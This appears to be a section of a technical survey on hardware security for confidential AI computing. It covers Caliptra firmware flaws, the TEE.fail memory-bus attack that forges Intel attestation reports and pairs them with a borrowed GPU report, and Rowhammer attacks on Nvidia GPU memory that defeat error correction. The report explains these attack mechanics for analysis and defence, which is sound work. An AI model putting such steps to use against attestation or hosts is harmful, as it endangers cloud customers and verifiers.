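The failure is most likely to go unnoticed when the same chip encrypts and decrypts the data. A chip that stores encrypted data externally and later reads it back with the same program will normally use the same batch sizes both times, so an attacker with access to the stored data could alter the first batch without detection. A developer's test would also miss the fault if it only encrypted and decrypted a message on the same firmware. A test against a tag computed elsewhere would reveal the fault, but only if it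 used several batches and no associated data. Caliptra's ROM tests AES-GCM at every cold start, but the fault is in the runtime.

The flaw affects runtime versions 2.0.0, 2.0.1 and 2.1.0, and an update can fix it. However, the corrected firmware will probably reject data that the old firmware encrypted, even if nobody has altered it. Owners would have to decrypt that data with the old firmware and encrypt it again with the new, with no reliable way to check whether the old data had been altered. Until the update arrives, programs can avoid the flaw by adding associated data to each message. A fixed label is enough, as long as both sides use the same one.

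### Debugging tokens and unchecked addresses

OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) concerns the procedure for opening the debugging ports of a chip that has left the factory. The chip sends its identifier and a random challenge, and the manufacturer's signing service returns a signed token that contains both. The affected versions check the token's signature but not whether its identifier matches the chip's. A person with access to the signing service could therefore request a token for chip A that contains chip B's challenge, and use it to unlock chip B.

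The project scores this flaw at 1.8 and describes its effect as limited. The flaw only works among chips that share the same unlocking key, and old tokens can't be reused because the challenge changes each time. Since the debugging state is one of the entries in *P*, an unlocked chip should also produce different measurements, which a verifier could notice. The flaw matters most to a manufacturer that lets an employee or contractor unlock only some of the chips that share a key.

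OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) describes three commands in runtime 2.1.0 that accept memory addresses without checking whether the sender may use them. A privileged attacker on the same chip can use these commands to put Caliptra out of service. The project describes any further impact as "integration-specific", meaning that it depends on what each manufacturer has placed at the addresses Caliptra can reach, which only that manufacturer is likely to know.

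The scores would be a poor guide for someone whose main concern is silent failure:

| Flaw | Score | Can an update fix chips in use? | Would a verifier notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked MCU firmware | 7.2 | Yes | Not known |
| Unchecked addresses | 6.8 | Yes | Yes, if Caliptra stops responding |
| Firmware altered after the check | 5.6 or 5.7 | No | No |
| Incomplete authentication tag | 5.1 | Yes | Only if it checks the tag by the standard |
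| Debugging token for the wrong chip | 1.8 | Only in the firmware, not the ROM | Probably |

The flaw that can put Caliptra out of service has a severity score more than a point higher than the one that hides altered firmware. A cloud company that loses money whenever its machines stop might agree with that ranking, but a verifier that relies on Caliptra's reports would consider the hidden alteration more serious.

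### What openness achieved

The public records are unusually precise, naming the faulty function in each case so that anyone can look it up in the source code. By comparison, Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of Nvidia's design from logs and patents, and Google had to extract a key from a processor to find AMD's error. Disclosure was also fairly quick. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), the project reserved a CVE number for the ROM flaw on 9 June and published the record on 4 August. For the AES-GCM flaw, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-6458* (2026) lists the corresponding dates as 16 April and 23 June.

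It is less certain that openness led to the discoveries. Neither OSV nor NVD names the people who found the flaws, who may have been outsiders reading the code or engineers at the founding companies. The debugging flaw was partly visible in the published specification, because its list of checks on a token does not include comparing the token's identifier with the chip's own. But the list also omits the challenge comparison, which the chip does perform, so a reader would have had to check the code to confirm the flaw.

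Outside reviewers had also examined Caliptra before, including NCC Group, whose audit found 26 vulnerabilities in an earlier version. Caliptra's developers write it in Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors behind security flaws in other firmware. The five flaws are missing or mistaken steps in otherwise valid code, which Rust cannot rule out, and none is described as a memory error.

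The project also issues its own vulnerability numbers and severity scores. This speeds up publication, but it means the people who wrote the code also judge how serious its flaws are. A second opinion would be most useful for the ROM flaw, whose rating depends on how likely an attacker is to control the MCU.

### One design in many chips

If many manufacturers adopt Caliptra, they will share its defects as well as its fixes. Whether this is better or worse depends on what a verifier needs. Suppose, for illustration, that any root-of-trust design has a 10% chance of containing a serious silent flaw, and that separate designs fail independently.

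A bank that rents a CPU and a GPU for confidential computing needs the root of trust in both to be sound. If each root-of-trust design independently has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that the bank is exposed to a flaw is 19% (1 − 0.9²) with two separate designs and 10% with a shared one. The bank is therefore better off with the shared design, even before counting any benefit from public review.

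An inspector who monitors chips from four manufacturers is concerned about losing all of the evidence at once. On average, a tenth of the manufacturers will have a flawed design, whether or not they share one. But the chance that all four are flawed is 10% with a shared design, compared with 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, with four separate designs, where some of the evidence will almost certainly remain good. Public review would have to make the shared design a thousand times less likely to be flawed to match that. This risk counts against any plan to use Caliptra as a common base for on-chip governance mechanisms.

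Real chips will fall somewhere between these cases, because manufacturers add their own hardware and firmware around Caliptra. The ROM flaw, for example, is exploitable only where the MCU can write to memory that Caliptra reads. Manufacturers can also choose how much to delegate to Caliptra. In the older passive mode, which versions 2.0 and 2.1 still support, the chip's own root of trust starts alongside Caliptra and sends it measurements. In subsystem mode, Caliptra also loads the MCU's firmware and controls whether debugging ports can be unlocked. Four of the five flaws arise only in subsystem mode, so a manufacturer that does not need that mode's extra functions could have avoided them by using passive mode.

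## TEE.fail: forged attestation from keys read off the memory bus

The Caliptra flaws are mistakes in code, but an attacker can also take attestation keys from a processor whose firmware has no known flaw, by recording the encrypted data that travels between the processor and its memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, published such an attack, *TEE.fail*, on 28 October 2025. They recorded this traffic on servers with DDR5, the newest type of server memory, using a device that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

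The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and a server's operator has both. The team attacked TDX and SGX on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5 processors. SGX is an older Intel TEE that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the company's statement on the research, adds the fourth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 to the list of Intel platforms.

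### Encryption that repeats itself

Intel and AMD encrypt a TEE's memory with AES-XTS, which is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted block. Someone watching the memory bus cannot decrypt a block but can see when it repeats.

In AES-XTS, the encrypted form of a data block *P* is:

*C* = E(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*

E is encryption with the memory key, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and *T* is a secret mask that depends on the address. The mask makes equal values at different addresses encrypt differently, but writing the same value to the same address again produces the same ciphertext.

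A toy version uses two-digit numbers, ordinary addition in place of ⊕, and the cipher from the microcode example, where E(*x*) is the last two digits of 7*x* + 3. The mask is 20 at address A and 31 at address B.

| Value written | Encrypted at address A | Encrypted at address B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98 | 86 |
| 6 | 05 | 93 |

If a program writes 5, 6 and 5 to address A, the observer records the encrypted values 98, 05 and 98, and learns that the first and third values written are equal. If the program's published code shows that it always writes 5 first, the observer also knows that 98 means 5 at that address. Intel describes the result as a dictionary that translates encrypted blocks into data.

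An attacker cannot build a complete dictionary, because a real 128-bit block has 2¹²⁸ possible values. The method works when a program chooses among a few values that the attacker can work out in advance.

Intel's first version of SGX, for personal computers, avoided this weakness by using probabilistic encryption, which mixes a changing value into every write so that repeated data does not produce repeated blocks. It also detected altered or replayed memory. But it covered only a few hundred megabytes, while a server may have to encrypt terabytes. Goodin (2025) reports in the Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that probabilistic encryption on that scale would severely slow the machine. The manufacturers gave up some protection to make TEEs large enough for cloud computing, and AI models need that size.

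### From repeated blocks to a signing key

Programs usually speed up ECDSA signing by splitting the secret nonce into short groups of bits and looking up each group in a table of precomputed results. With groups of four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit nonce takes 64 lookups. An observer with a dictionary of the 16 entries can recognise each one as the program uses it and recover the whole nonce, and from it the signing key. Chuang and colleagues needed to record only one signature to do this.

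Careful programming does not prevent this. Cryptographic software is often written to be "constant-time", which means that its running time and the memory addresses it uses do not depend on secrets, but the values it writes to memory still do.

On Intel's processors, the researchers extracted the key that each chip uses to approve the keys that sign attestation reports. Intel certifies this key, and a small Intel program called the Provisioning Certification Enclave holds it. Both SGX and TDX depend on this key. The researchers used it to approve signing keys of their own and could then sign any report they liked on any computer, including one without an Intel processor.

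The processors the team extracted keys from had the status "UpToDate", the highest that Intel's verification assigns. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the team forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed Intel's standard verification at that level. A verifier that also compared the measurements with approved values would have rejected this report, but an attacker could copy the approved values into a forged one. Customers could protect themselves against EntrySign by requiring newer firmware, but no version is safe from TEE.fail.

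The result for AMD was narrower. Zen 5 has a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the host's software from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory but does not hide traffic on the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library, running inside a confidential virtual machine, which breaks the secrecy of a customer's work. They do not report extracting the key AMD's Secure Processor uses to sign attestation reports, so their evidence for forged attestation comes from Intel.

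Protecting the attestation key better would not be enough on Intel either. In an attack on Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its transactions confidential, the researchers took a key directly from Secret's software without attacking Intel's attestation programs. They used that key to obtain the master key shared by the whole network.

### A genuine report from someone else's GPU

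The researchers did not extract a key from any Nvidia GPU. They did not need one, because the H100's attestation report does not state which virtual machine the GPU is serving. An operator with a stolen Intel key could therefore deceive a customer as follows.

1. The customer sends a nonce and asks for evidence about the virtual machine and the GPU.
2. The operator writes a false CPU report with the nonce and the approved measurements, and signs it with keys approved by the stolen one.
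3. The operator passes the nonce to a genuine GPU in another machine, which returns a correctly signed report.
4. The customer checks both reports, finds nothing wrong, and sends the data to a program running without any protection.

Every statement in the GPU's report is true, but the nonce shows only that a genuine GPU has just answered, not that this GPU will do the customer's work. If the customer relies on the verifier inside the virtual machine, the operator can skip step 3, because the operator now controls that verifier too.

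Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX virtual machines with confidential GPUs. They ran a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model outside any TEE, and both passed Nvidia's attestation. They wrote on their website, as quoted by Goodin, that they did not own a GPU.

### Attempts to tie the two reports together

One way to bind the CPU and GPU reports would be to have the CPU's report identify the GPU. A TDX report has 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill with any data, which is enough for a hash of the GPU's report. This would help against an operator who pairs an uncompromised CPU with a different GPU, but not against someone with a stolen Intel key, who can write anything in those 64 bytes.

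Alternatively, the GPU could include a fingerprint of its encrypted session with the driver in its report. A report borrowed from a GPU that is busy with someone else's session would then fail verification. An attacker could still rent or buy a GPU, open a session with it from an unprotected virtual machine, and combine its genuine report with a forged CPU report. The customer's data would pass through that virtual machine unencrypted. The fingerprint would make it harder for an operator to claim a GPU it cannot use, but it would not protect the customer's data once the CPU's key has leaked.

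Since the disclosure, the industry has worked mainly on checking the TDX and GPU reports together. Intel (2026) states that its verification service can now attest a confidential virtual machine and its H100 or B200 GPUs in one procedure. In August 2026, Asad and Grunseid still described the evidence as a TDX report and a GPU report. Checking the reports together does not by itself prove that they come from the same machine.

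Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia have addressed the problem more directly for Microsoft's Azure cloud. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, propose a common format for the verifier's conclusions. To prevent substitutions like those in TEE.fail, customers are supposed to release secrets only if the verifier has established that all the components are trustworthy and bound to each other. The format has a field for this result, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown".

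The field is optional, however, and it only reports a binding without creating one. The proposal is an unfinished draft, and its trust model assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over links such as NVLink, an assumption that rules out many large models. A customer using it should treat a missing field or an "unknown" as a failure. Nvidia does not appear to have announced a change that ties the GPU's own report to a particular virtual machine.

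Other efforts try to establish who holds the processor. According to the Ritual engineer's review, Azure's attestation includes a Microsoft signature showing that the machine runs in Azure. Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines had no equivalent, though Google was reportedly working on one. Intel has specified a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a hosting company signs the identifier of each processor it controls, but had not released the tools for it. The Proof of Cloud project sends people to confirm where particular processors are. The review found no comparable plan for AMD's SEV-SNP.

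### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks from September 2025 had already broken TEEs at the memory connection, but only with the older DDR4 memory.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the device does | Records traffic | Redirects memory addresses | Records traffic |
| Reported cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| TEEs attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

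WireTap, from the Georgia Tech and Purdue group, used the same dictionary method. It extracted an SGX attestation key in under 45 minutes, and the researchers used a forged report to join Secret Network's test network and receive its master secret. The step to DDR5 matters for accelerators because the TDX servers that host confidential GPUs use it.

Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory instead of just observing it. It uses a device that makes two addresses refer to the same memory location, which let the researchers read and write protected SGX memory. KU Leuven notes that Intel and AMD had issued software fixes for BadRAM, an earlier attack of this type. Those fixes check for duplicate addresses when the machine starts. Shen and Qin explain that Battering RAM evades them. It can do so because the device can begin redirecting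 addresses after the check.

Intel says that an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against attacks that redirect memory addresses. It does not claim that the mode protects against attacks that record memory traffic, such as TEE.fail, which worked on a fifth-generation Xeon.

Intel told the researchers that new microcode cannot change the encryption circuit in existing processors, so no update can stop it from producing repeated blocks. Software can work around this by giving half of each 128-bit block to a counter that starts at a random value and changes with every write. This doubles the memory the data takes up, and programmers have to rearrange their software. That may be acceptable for a small program that handles keys, but probably not for the weights of a large model.

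### The exclusion and the advertising

The manufacturers mainly answered that they had never promised to resist such attacks. Intel pointed to a 2021 publication describing the limits of its memory encryption, and declined to assign CVE numbers to WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fixes, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. AMD told Goodin by email that SEV-SNP can reduce the risk from someone who extracts data from memory after switching the machine off, but not from someone who taps the memory while the machine is running.

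Nvidia replied that physical security, together with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduces the risk to its GPUs. Relying on physical security is reasonable, but the researchers had just forged TDX attestation reports.

Customers could easily have thought that TEEs protected against physical attacks. Goodin found an Nvidia statement that its TEE protects against infrastructure owners "or anyone with physical access to the servers". Meta used similar words, paraphrasing the Confidential Computing Consortium. Anthropic mentioned protections against physical attacks in a post about possible uses of TEEs, and Microsoft's marketing didn't mention that such attacks were excluded. Goodin counted more than a dozen other organisations that gave confusing, misleading or false assurances.

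Some of these companies add their own protections. Meta told Goodin that its safeguards for WhatsApp would stop an attacker from impersonating its servers, though it did not dispute that TEE.fail could extract secrets from the AMD processors.

Schneier (2025) rejects the manufacturers' defence in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, arguing that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. Rob Stubbs, a reader, replied in the comments that a TEE's main benefits are protection from malicious software on the same machine and proof of which code is running. He argued that resisting every physical attack requires tamper-resistant enclosures like those of dedicated key-storage devices.

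A TEE that stops a hostile administrator from attacking through software is worth having, and the manufacturers did document the limits of its protection against physical attacks. But excluding attacks on the memory bus fits badly with the Consortium's threat model, which includes tapping the connections between chips. It also fits badly with Nvidia's white paper, which excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks, because this attack is harder to call sophisticated now that the equipment no longer costs $170,000. The fault is therefore mostly in disclosure, since the companies advertised the protection but put the exception in technical papers.

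The exclusion also matters when the customer's machine is physically secure, although it reads as a warning only about the machine under attack. A large cloud company's guards and access controls protect the data in that machine's memory, but they don't protect against a key taken from a different processor, which the attacker might have bought second-hand and opened at home. A dishonest administrator with only software access to the cloud could use that key to forge a report for an unprotected virtual machine, and a verifier that accepts any genuine Intel processor would accept the forged report.

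Intel advises verifiers to know how well the platforms they trust are physically protected, and says that owners can show which processors they control. A standard attestation report does not provide that information. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement".

### When the verifier distrusts the owner

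Other arrangements can partly fill the gap that the exclusion leaves for a bank renting GPUs. Rezabek (2026) observes that in an ordinary cloud, the parties who supply the hardware, manage the host and run the virtual machine are usually one company or are bound by contracts with legal recourse. The bank can also accept only processors that the cloud company has identified as its own, which would block a key stolen elsewhere.

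When TEE.fail was disclosed, The Hacker News reported no evidence that it had been used in a real attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack would leave little evidence. The recording device does not alter the machine, the attacker can remove it after extracting the key, and the forged reports carry valid signatures.

None of the bank's safeguards work if the owner is the suspect, as a regulator or treaty partner would have to assume. The owner has the physical access that the manufacturers' threat models exclude. A signed statement of ownership would confirm only that the suspect has the processor. A list of known processors would stop the owner from using keys from unlisted chips, but the owner could extract a key from a listed processor and keep that processor in service.

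Blockchain networks have already faced this situation, because many admit anyone whose machine passes attestation, and members can profit from cheating. On BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator with a forged report could read confidential orders and trade ahead of them without detection. The Ritual engineer's review found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already controlled admission by means other than attestation or began to do so. Secret Network paused the admission of new members and drew up a list of trusted machines. It later let machines hosted in Azure join without individual approval, relying on Microsoft's signature.

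## Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory and the limits of error correction

Unlike TEE.fail, which needs a recording device on the memory bus, a Rowhammer attack requires no physical access to the machine. The attacker's program reads some parts of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring parts it has no permission to use. Researchers have studied the effect in CPU memory for more than a decade. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 found it in the memory of Nvidia GPUs, and the latest defeated the error correction that Nvidia had recommended as protection.

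### How reading one row changes another

Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a cell and arrange the cells in rows. To read a cell, the chip activates its whole row, and each activation leaks a little charge from nearby rows. The chip compensates by refreshing every row many times a second. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

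Hardware isolation does not prevent Rowhammer attacks, because it only checks which addresses a program uses. The attacking program reads only its own memory, so every access is allowed.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on a GPU with its own separate memory, an RTX A6000. This is a workstation card from Ampere, the generation before Hopper. Flipping a bit took at least 12,300 activations of a nearby row within the 23 milliseconds between refreshes. As a countermeasure, the memory tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only 16 rows in each bank, a block of rows that the chip operates as a unit. The attack defeated this countermeasure by activating more than 16 rows in a bank.

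### From model weights to the host

GPUHammer reports eight bit flips in four of the A6000's memory banks, after about 30 hours of testing per bank. Even one flip can ruin a neural network if it hits the right bit. The paper tested this on five image-recognition models that stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. One such flip cut the models' average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%, while flips in less important bits had almost no effect.

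The damaged model keeps returning answers, so the failure goes unnoticed until someone checks the quality of those answers. Attestation would not reveal the damage either, because it does not cover model weights. However, the attack required the attacker and the victim to take turns on the same GPU, with error correction switched off.

In three studies made public in April 2026, researchers attacked page tables, which the GPU stores in its own memory and uses to translate a program's memory addresses into physical locations. If a bit flip makes an entry in the attacker's table point to another part of that table, the attacker's program can rewrite the table and reach any data on the GPU. Entries can also point to the host computer's memory, and all three teams used this to take over the host, starting from a program without special privileges.

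The IOMMU is a unit that lets a host restrict which parts of its memory a device may access. The attacks in *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) and *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) work only if the IOMMU is off, which is the default setting according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) succeeded with the IOMMU on by altering data that the GPU is allowed to write and that Nvidia's driver trusts, which caused the driver to overwrite other parts of the operating system's memory. On the GPU itself, they stole secret keys from an Nvidia cryptographic library and read the weights of a language model.

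The fifth study is by Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, whose comparison supplies the flip counts in this table.

| Study | Cards with flips | Flips per bank on the RTX A6000 | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 2.0 | Model accuracy destroyed |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 2.2 | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 | Control of the host, IOMMU on |
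| GDDRHammer | Most of 25 models | 94.8 | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 14,311 | Control of the host, error correction on |

Other reports give different counts, partly because they measure different things. Tom's Hardware reports 202 flips for GeForge on the A6000, which at 2.2 per bank would mean the team searched about 90 banks. For GDDRHammer, TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* gives an average of 129 flips per bank instead of 94.8, and it is unclear why.

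### Which RTX 6000?

Press reports also differ on which generation of Nvidia card GDDRHammer affects. Nvidia has used similar names for several cards, including the RTX A6000 from the Ampere generation and the RTX 6000 from the later Ada Lovelace generation. TechRadar writes "RTX 6000" but describes the affected cards as Ampere. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, names both generations but later says researchers have demonstrated the attack only on the RTX 3060 and the A6000, both Ampere cards.

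The evidence of bit flips is firm only for Ampere. *GPU Memory Exploits*, a web page about GDDRHammer and GeForge, lists "Ampere and Ada 6000 GPUs" among the 25 models that the GDDRHammer team examined, but being tested does not mean the Ada card's bits flipped. Lin and colleagues found no flips when they tried the stronger GPUThor attack on Ada cards, including the 6000.

### Why GPUThor found so many more flips

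GPUThor spends more of each refresh period activating the rows that cause bit flips. It reaches up to 110,000 activations, about nine times the number needed for a flip, compared with about 16,000 for GPUHammer. With error correction off, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on the four cards. The worst result for DDR4 CPU memory is about 550,000 flips per gigabyte. On the A6000, the time needed to find a usable flip and take over the host fell from 22 hours to about a minute.

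The team also repeated the original GPUHammer method on all four cards and found 658 flips on the A5000 but only about 20 on each of the others. The 2025 study could have reported a much worse problem if the researchers had started with a different card. Flip counts depend so heavily on the card and the method that finding no flips is weak evidence that a type of memory is safe.

### How error correction mistakes three flips for one

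An error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits to each word of memory so that the hardware can find and repair errors. The common scheme corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. A small version protects four data bits with four check bits. The data goes into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit word, and the bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 make the number of ones even in each of these groups:

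- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

Bit 8 makes the number of ones in the whole word even. The data 1011 then becomes 01100110.

If one of the first seven bits flips, the total number of ones becomes odd, and the failed checks' numbers add up to the position of the flip. If two bits flip, the total stays even but at least one check fails, so the hardware detects an error it cannot repair. Three flips make the total odd, just as one does.

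| Flipped bits | Word in memory | Failed checks | Number of ones | What the hardware does | Data returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01100110 | None | Even | Nothing | 1011 |
| 5 | 01101110 | 1 and 4 | Odd | Corrects bit 5 | 1011 |
| 5 and 6 | 01101010 | 1 and 2 | Even | Reports an error | None |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 01101000 | 4 | Odd | "Corrects" bit 4 | 1100 |

In the last row, the hardware changes a fourth bit that was correct. The result passes every check, and the hardware records it as a successful repair. Longer codes catch some triple flips because the failed checks point to a position that does not exist, but they miss others.

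Nvidia has not published its error-correcting code. Lin and colleagues infer from the errors the A6000 corrected that eight check bits protect each 128 bits of data. That is slightly too few to guarantee detecting every double bit flip, so the real code must either differ in some detail from the one they infer or miss a few double flips.

### GPUThor with error correction on

With error correction off, the GPUThor tests produced 387 double flips and two triple flips within words of this size. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips. TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l’attacco che aggira l’ECC delle GPU NVIDIA* misreports these as results with error correction on. The GPUThor team could turn on error correction only for the A6000, because the other three cards were in a cloud that did not allow it.

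On that A6000, the researchers found 94 detected but uncorrectable errors and one silent error in four banks. The silent error followed the pattern in the last row of the table. Three bits flipped, and the card changed a fourth and counted this as a correction. The error was in a usable part of a page table entry, and the team used it to gain full control of the host, even with the IOMMU on.

The detected errors were also exploitable. The card stops all programs about 10 milliseconds after such an error, and until then they can keep using the corrupted data. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in places suitable for the attack. With the IOMMU off, the attacking program needed less than one millisecond to take over the host, and it kept its new privileges after the GPU stopped.

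The attack took about four days to find suitable bits and less than two minutes to use them. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can start sooner. The A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each required a reset. After 18 hours, the card marked itself as eligible for replacement under warranty.

The evidence for silent corruption while error correction is enabled comes from a single triple flip on one card. Other measurements suggest that this was not an isolated event. The A6000 had about one triple flip for every 100 double flips, and the A5000, without error correction, had two triple flips and 306 double flips. Silent errors are therefore rare, but one is enough for an attacker who can keep trying for days.

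### Nvidia's advice and its reply

Nvidia advised GPU owners in July 2025 to switch on error correction. Many did not, partly because it takes up about 6% of the memory and slows programs down. In the GPUHammer tests, it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default.

The advice was sound as a first step, because error correction repairs isolated bit flips, which are the vast majority, and it stopped all four earlier attacks. But error correction is not enough to stop GPUThor, as Lin and colleagues told Nvidia on 29 April 2026.

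Nvidia responded with a security notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access* lists Nvidia's recommendations as error correction, IOMMU isolation, error-count monitoring and limits on untrusted programs. Nvidia thus still recommends error correction, but no longer as the only defence.

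The IOMMU blocks the demonstrated route to the host from a detected error, but not from a silent one. Monitoring can help because hammering normally causes many corrected errors before it causes one the attacker can use. However, GPUThor found that the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrections. Limiting who may run programs is probably the most effective measure, but a cloud company that rents GPUs to strangers can hardly do this.

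Better protection would require new hardware. One option is a stronger error-correcting code that can handle several bit flips per word. Another is refresh management, in which the memory signals that a row is being accessed too often and gets extra time to refresh the neighbouring rows. Sims notes that the GDDR6 standard already includes refresh management.

### What is known about data-centre accelerators

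All the confirmed flips occurred in GDDR6, a type of memory that sits in separate chips around the GPU. Nvidia's main data-centre accelerators use HBM, which has a different structure. The published tests of HBM are few:

| Memory | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2 chips | Earlier laboratory tests outside a GPU | Flips after about 20,000 activations |
| HBM2 in an A30 | GPUThor, on 1 GB of memory | No flips |
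| HBM2e in an A100 | GPUHammer, on four banks | No flips |

The laboratory result means HBM is not immune in principle. The A100 result is weak evidence of safety, since the same method also found very few flips on most of the GDDR6 cards that later proved very vulnerable. The A30 result is stronger evidence because it came from the newer attack, but the test covered only a small part of one card's memory. Neither team tested the HBM3 in Hopper GPUs or the HBM3e in Blackwell's data-centre models.

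Newer memory chips also have built-in error correction. This makes attacks harder, but it can also hide single flips from researchers, so a test that finds no flips may have missed some. Lin and colleagues warn in the GPUHammer paper that this correction, too, can repair data incorrectly when several bits flip. According to the GPUBreach paper, Nvidia's Rowhammer notice suggests that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected.

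TecnoAndroid says that GPUThor remains feasible on the A100, but the paper supports only the claim that the A100's error correction might miss a triple flip if an attacker could cause one. Nobody has yet reported a flip on an A100.

The Ampere cards with confirmed bit flips predate Nvidia's confidential computing mode. That mode assigns each GPU to a single customer, so an attacker cannot run a program on the GPU that holds the victim's data. The GPUHammer paper concludes that this blocks its attack on other customers' models, but the team did not test this conclusion.

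Limiting each GPU to one customer does not help if that customer or the chip's owner is the attacker. The main firmware of the GPU's system processor is in GPU memory. A bit flip there after the start-up check would change the running code but not its recorded measurement, much as in the Caliptra ROM flaw. The risk remains theoretical, and on Hopper an attacker would first have to show that Rowhammer can flip bits in the HBM.

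## How flaws in security chips are found and repaired

Outside researchers found the flaws in Infineon's keys, AMD's microcode check and Nvidia's GPU memory only after the chips were on sale. Manufacturers can look for flaws earlier with tests, mathematical proofs and paid reviews, but none of these methods catches every silent failure. If a flaw gets past them, the repair has to be one that a remote verifier can recognise.

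### Tests with known answers

A known-answer test runs a cryptographic function on a fixed input and compares the output with a stored correct result. A chip that does this at start-up can detect a damaged circuit or corrupted code before anyone relies on either. Revision 2.0 of the CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra specification, dated July 2025, requires the chip to stop booting if a start-up test fails. If a test of one algorithm fails later, Caliptra must refuse every operation that depends on that algorithm.

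The specification calls for tests of signatures and hashes in the boot ROM and in both later stages of firmware, but for tests of AES only in the boot ROM. The stated reason is that the later stages use algorithms the ROM has already tested. That reasoning holds for a circuit that all the stages share, but each stage has its own code for operating the circuit, and the AES-GCM flaw was in the runtime's code.

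Even a test in the runtime could have missed that flaw. A program can process a message in one call or in several:

one call: tag = F(message)

several calls: *S*₁ = U(*S*₀, batch 1), *S*₂ = U(*S*₁, batch 2), tag = T(*S*₂)

*S* is the intermediate result, which the firmware saves after one batch and restores before the next. A test that passes the whole message in one call does not need the saved *S*, so an error in saving it cannot change the answer. To catch such an error, a test needs several batches and no associated data.

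As Espressif's faults show, tests of a signature check need to include invalid signatures, because a check that accepts everything will pass any test that uses only valid ones.

### Health tests for random numbers

A random number generator has no known answer, so its designers use health tests, which look for statistical signs of failure. The NIST standard by Sonmez Turan and colleagues (SP 800-90B) describes two that run continuously on the raw noise. The repetition count test raises an alarm when the same value appears *C* times in a row:

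*C* = 1 + ⌈−log₂ α / *H*⌉

*H* is the min-entropy that the manufacturer claims for each sample, α is the acceptable rate of false alarms, and the brackets mean rounding up. With one bit per sample and α = 2⁻²⁰, the test raises an alarm after 21 identical samples in a row. The adaptive proportion test counts how often a value recurs among the next several hundred samples, so it catches a value that is too common but rarely repeats back to back.

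The same rule could have exposed the false zeros from AMD's RDSEED instruction. If each 32-bit word should have 32 bits of min-entropy, *C* is 2, so two equal words in a row trigger the alarm. If one word in ten were a false zero, independently of the others, two in a row would appear after 110 words on average. A sound source would cause a false alarm about once in four billion words.

However, the standard's tests check the noise source, not the words that programs receive. If the false zeros arose between the two, the tests could not have caught them. Health tests also do not cover how software uses good random numbers, which is where Infineon's key generation went wrong.

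### Second implementations, fuzzing and proofs

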